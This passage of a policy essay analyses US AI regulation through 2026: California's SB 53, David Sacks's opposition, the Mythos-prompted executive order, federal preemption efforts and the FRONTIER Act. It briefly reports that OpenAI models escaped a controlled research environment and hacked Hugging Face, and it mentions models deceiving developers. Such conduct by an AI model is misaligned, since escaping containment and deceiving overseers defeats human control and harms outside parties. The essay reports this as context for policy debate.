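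California's own bills show how quickly definitions can diverge. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 allows 15 days and requires a report only if someone is hurt. If two states had adopted one bill each, a laboratory that lost its weights would have had to report to one and perhaps not to the other. Fifty such laws could be wasteful together even if each were reasonable. The laboratory would need lawyers to work out which states counted the event as an incident, what it could redact in each and how many fines it risked. A startup would have to read all fifty definitions to learn that it was exempt, and check again whenever a legislature changed one.

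SB 53 reduces this problem slightly by letting the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. The law also bars California's cities and counties from writing new rules on the same subject, so Wiener and his colleagues accepted the argument against a patchwork of rules within their own state.

The argument is a good reason for a single federal law with similar duties, which Amodei also wanted. He and Sacks disagreed about what should happen until Congress passed one. Amodei would have kept state laws in the meantime, while Sacks had backed a moratorium with no federal replacement. Differing reports are a real burden, but for the large laboratories the burden seems modest compared with the benefit of having some rules.

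### Mythos and the June 2026 order

In November, Fortune (2025) reported Sacks's claim that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, had turned Americans against AI. He cited a survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The survey shows a gap in opinion but is not evidence that a foundation caused it. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reported that at Davos in January Sacks called Americans' pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and worried that 1,200 state AI laws could make the US lose the race with China.

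In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, and gave access only to selected organisations. The model had found thousands of major vulnerabilities in web browsers, operating systems and other software, and 99 percent of them had not yet been fixed, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). Nobody had used the model to cause a disaster, but *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that its abilities alone alarmed the White House enough to consider reviewing frontier models before release.

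Officials drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days early, so that it could help find and fix vulnerabilities. Joining was voluntary, and the draft ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks telephoned Trump that morning, and the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, with some executives already on their way. Officials thought Sacks supported the order until the night before, when he began warning that the voluntary review could become mandatory (Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*).

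Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order but that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, like Sacks, had helped to stop it. Musk denied this, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

The objection to a 90-day review was partly sound. Neil Chilson, who had also defended the moratorium, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, and the government might not have had the staff to test them all. But the review would have delayed only a model's release, not the research behind it, and a laboratory could have kept training its next model in the meantime. It would therefore have set America back by less than 90 days, which is a third to a half of the six-to-nine-month lead over China that Sacks later estimated.

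Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It cut the period by 60 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found no other notable differences from the May draft. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period and the voluntary framework, and had pushed for the clause against licensing (Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026)). But the May draft already contained the framework and the clause, so the shorter period was the clearest change he won. Anthropic welcomed the signed order as "an important step", according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

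The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, based on their cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon would not be covered. The order combines an optional check before harm with criminal enforcement afterwards, telling the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

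### What would count as evidence

Sacks explained his view of such measures in an interview the following week. "AI has become the new climate change," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He meant that people were demanding government intervention to stop an imminent catastrophe with "very little evidence to support it". But he said he was "open to evidence", and that if there was a real problem, "we should do something about it". In the same interview he described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

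Those statements are hard to reconcile unless "evidence" means damage that has already happened, in which case being open to evidence amounts to waiting for the first catastrophe. If a dangerous ability is enough, Mythos was evidence by his own description. More evidence came in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn mentions no injuries, so SB 53 would probably have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Someone who wants evidence before acting therefore has a reason to support broader reporting rules than California's.

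Sacks's position shifted in September, after Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and asked the government for an antitrust exemption so that they could discuss how. Sacks replied that they needed no permission. Bolt (2026) applauded this answer in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Sacks told Bloomberg on 14 September that safety was a developer's basic duty and that companies should not trade it for protection from antitrust law or liability. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that a company that releases unsafe technology could face civil or even criminal cases. He also supported standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors were truly independent (凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026, a Chinese account of the interview).

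Sacks was right that a company may slow down on its own. But it would lose ground to its competitors, and an agreement with them to slow down could break antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for the exemption.

Liability is also a better deterrent than it was when California debated SB 1047. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so it could pay for a billion-dollar disaster. A smaller laboratory might not be able to, and compensation would not help anyone the disaster had killed.

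Sacks's support for audits brought him closer to Anthropic than either side's language suggested. He had attacked the company for supporting SB 53, which requires transparency but not an audit, so on this point he had endorsed something stronger than the law. He also now described AI as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, though a year earlier he had dismissed the doomers because five companies were competing.

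### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

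Most of this fits what Sacks had said two weeks before the signing. The companies remain responsible for safety, no agency has to approve a model, and outsiders check the work. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to* (2026) described investors and founders in October as ebullient about the White House's hands-off approach. It is harder to judge whether the auditors meet Sacks's condition that they be independent, because the companies hire them. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they may start work without a common measure of what is adequate.

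The minimum standards fit his position less well. In May he had objected to a voluntary review because it might become mandatory, and Congress could turn a written national standard into law even more easily. For now, a company that misses the December deadline breaks only a promise, but California can still fine it if it ignores the safety framework it published under SB 53.

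## The December 2025 executive order and the federal bills that followed

California can still enforce SB 53 because every attempt to displace state AI laws has so far failed. After the Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium, the next attempt came in November 2025. At Trump's urging, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year but which needs Democratic votes in the Senate. Some Republicans proposed exempting state laws that protect children or prevent fraud, but the leaders still had to give up in early December, as reported in aggregoctt's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

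By then a draft executive order had leaked. It gave Sacks a part in almost every step and attacked SB 53 as based on speculation about catastrophe. The order Trump signed on 11 December kept Sacks's role, but the only state law it mentions is Colorado's.

### What the order does

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It directs federal agencies to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress passes such a standard.

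The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state AI laws it considered onerous, in consultation with Sacks and other White House advisers. The list had to include any law that requires AI models to alter truthful outputs, or that forces companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution.

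A state with a law on the list would lose its BEAD "non-deployment funds", the broadband money left over after it has paid to build its networks. This was a smaller threat than losing the whole grant, which Senator Cantwell had feared in June. But the order also told every agency to consider a similar condition on its discretionary grants. A state that had already passed an offending law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted, so California, for example, could have received a research grant without repealing SB 53.

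The order also gave tasks to two independent regulators. One of them, the FCC, was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order bears most directly on SB 53, which is mainly a reporting and disclosure law. The FCC's 90 days start only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, so a late list delays the FCC.

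The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, had to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory is that a state forces a developer to deceive its customers when it requires the developer's model to distort the truth. This theory fits discrimination laws poorly. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the rejection is a decision, not a true or false statement, and a law that changes the decision need not deceive anyone. The theory also doesn't apply to SB 53, which does not regulate outputs.

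Finally, the order directed Sacks and Kratsios to write a legislative recommendation for Congress. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. These exemptions limit only the recommendation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

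The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a president cannot preempt state law alone. Preemption requires a statute passed by Congress or a regulation that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. An executive order only instructs federal officials. State attorneys general could therefore still enforce their states' AI laws after Trump signed the order, and the task force would have to persuade judges to stop them.

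The order suggests three kinds of argument. One is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states, and sometimes laws that burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs outside California. SB 53 applies the same duties to a laboratory in San Francisco as to one in Texas, so it would be hard to attack on this ground.

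The claim that existing federal regulations preempt state law is even weaker for frontier models, because there are hardly any binding federal rules that SB 53 could conflict with.

The First Amendment is a more serious threat. Governments can generally require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it judges catastrophic risk, which is partly a matter of opinion, so a developer could argue that SB 53 resembles the social media law. California could reply that the company is describing its own safety procedures, much as a chemical plant does.

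The funding condition also has a legal problem. Congress wrote the 1984 drinking-age condition into law, but it attached no AI condition to BEAD, and the order applies its own condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Even a condition that would lose in court can influence a legislature, since a small state may prefer to drop a bill rather than spend two years litigating over its grants.

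### Sacks's "one rulebook"

Sacks defended the plan that December as "one rulebook" for AI. He argued that AI is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under federal authority, because a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over a national telecommunications network. In response to worries about the plan, he said that general state laws would still protect children, local communities would keep control over data centres, and creators already relied on federal copyright law. On censorship, he thought the greater danger came from Democratic states that forced political bias into models.

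Sacks was right that Congress could write a single rule, but that does not mean states must wait until it does. Texas can require emissions tests for a car sold there even if a company designed it in Michigan and built it in Ohio. Sacks's argument establishes who may set a national standard, but at the time there was none for frontier models.

Several Republicans objected on similar grounds. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order could not preempt state legislation, though Congress could. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, wanted states to remain free to protect children and families. EPIC, a privacy group, has long argued that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed. Congress could then write national rules without removing stronger state protections, though companies would still face different laws in different states.

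### The first year of enforcement

Colorado's AI Act was the first big target. It required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department also challenged the law in court. No judge had ruled on their arguments when Colorado changed the law. On 14 May the state repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

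The lawsuits probably helped bring this about, but they were not the only cause. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the act in 2025, before Trump signed his order, and Governor Polis had never been comfortable with it. The replacement did not end the dispute. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that xAI's suit continued, enforcement was suspended, and the state's attorney general had scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October.

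A court did rule in another of xAI's cases, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", which adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that the judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI appealed. The ruling is little help in predicting what will happen to SB 53, since xAI relied on free speech rather than interstate commerce and lost largely because of its delay.

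The FTC published its statement in July, about four months late and only as a proposal. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that the proposal mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier. Even a final statement would only state the agency's view of the law, and a court could disagree.

The White House published its recommendation to Congress in March 2026, the month Sacks left his post. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. It also said states should not regulate the development of AI, which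 it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

The distinction between developing AI and using it spares from preemption much of what the Republican governors worried about losing. It leaves frontier laws such as SB 53 most exposed, because they regulate the developer before anyone has used the model to do harm. The order's only named example of a bad state law, however, was about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, which is largely a matter of use.

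States kept legislating after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, and Illinois legislators passed their own frontier AI bill, SB 315, in the spring. In October, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose whether AI contributed to layoffs.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years but left their laws on use and deployment in place. Unlike the moratorium, it would also have made much of what the state frontier laws require a federal duty. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)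 concluded that the wording could displace all three state frontier laws.

A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum that overrides weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in force, which is why many states can have a minimum wage above the federal rate. Under ceiling preemption, states may not go beyond the federal rule. Federal food labelling law is close to this, since states generally cannot require a different nutrition panel.

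Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress on 16 June to remove the preemption. The White House, by contrast, had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI joked that the draft was a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The institute opposed passing it as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

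### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment that same week. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

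The bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses SB 53's computing threshold and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents. Further duties would depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework.
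- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, not just whether it followed its own rules.

The standard for "good enough" is loose. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a million deaths. That is 1,000 expected deaths, so a developer could argue that the model passes if it will probably save 2,000 lives through better medicine. Many people would reject that risk, especially if they had no say in it.

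The bill's emergency power is much stronger than anything in SB 53, and it is the clearest power in any of the proposals to act before harm occurs. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

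The bill is more lenient towards verifiers once harm has occurred. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verification organisation only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more firms to take on the work, but a careless verifier would have little to fear from a lawsuit. The main check on it would be the Commerce Department's power to revoke its licence.

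### What would happen to SB 53

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53 as a target even though it is already in force, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The filed bill would therefore put a ceiling on state law in these areas. States could keep general laws, rules for the people and companies that use AI, and laws protecting minors.

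The table compares this with a floor that contained the same federal duties.

| SB 53 today | FRONTIER Act as filed | The same duties as a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework with risk thresholds that the company chooses | Federal framework replaces it, with minimum requirements and a yearly audit | Federal framework applies, and California may demand more |
| Report on stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury | Federal report replaces it, whether or not anyone is hurt | Federal report applies, and California's weaker rule gives way |
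| Whistleblower protection | Probably survives, as it is not among the subjects closed to states | Survives |
| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | California may opt in to enforce the federal duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | California may enforce the federal duties and any stronger ones of its own |

Even the federal ceiling would set stricter rules for the biggest laboratories than SB 53 does. A laboratory that ignored its own framework for 30 days could owe $30 million for one violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

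Smaller companies could avoid the federal requirement, however. For example, SB 53 would require a safety framework from a developer that trains a model above the threshold, earned $600 million last year and has spent $800 million on AI in three years. The FRONTIER Act would not, because the developer has spent less than $1 billion. The developer would therefore no longer need to have a framework if the federal act overrode stricter state rules, but it still would if the act only set a minimum.

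Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If the preemption took effect as soon as the president signed the bill, there would also be a period when neither California's framework rule nor the federal one applied.

The ceiling would do more harm later if the federal rules turned out to be too weak. The Commerce Department could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the federal duties to those developers, and states might be barred from stepping in. The three-year limit in the June draft would have forced Congress to revisit the question, but the sponsors' summary of the July bill gives no end date.

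A federal floor would leave states free to respond, but it would also allow the patchwork of state rules that Sacks had warned about. Congress could limit that patchwork by requiring states to accept the federal report form and letting them add only duties with a real safety purpose.

### After the midterms

The bill then stalled. In September, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of its sponsors, pressed for a committee vote and for new language on containing models after the OpenAI incident, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). In mid-September, Trahan and another Democrat, Don Beyer, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act on AI at once. But by the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News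 From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). As of September, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) was the bill's referral to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it.

The November elections changed who will write the next version. Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Trahan put her name to a federal ceiling on state rules in July, but in November she called for a federal floor that would let states go further. Her new position is closer to that of the state legislators who wrote to Congress in June. A Democratic majority will also no longer need Obernolte's agreement to bring a bill to a vote in the House.

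H.R. 9925 needs 60 votes in the Senate and, unless Congress can override a veto, Trump's signature. His order says that a national framework "must forbid" state laws that conflict with its policy, which is hard to reconcile with a federal minimum that states may exceed. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
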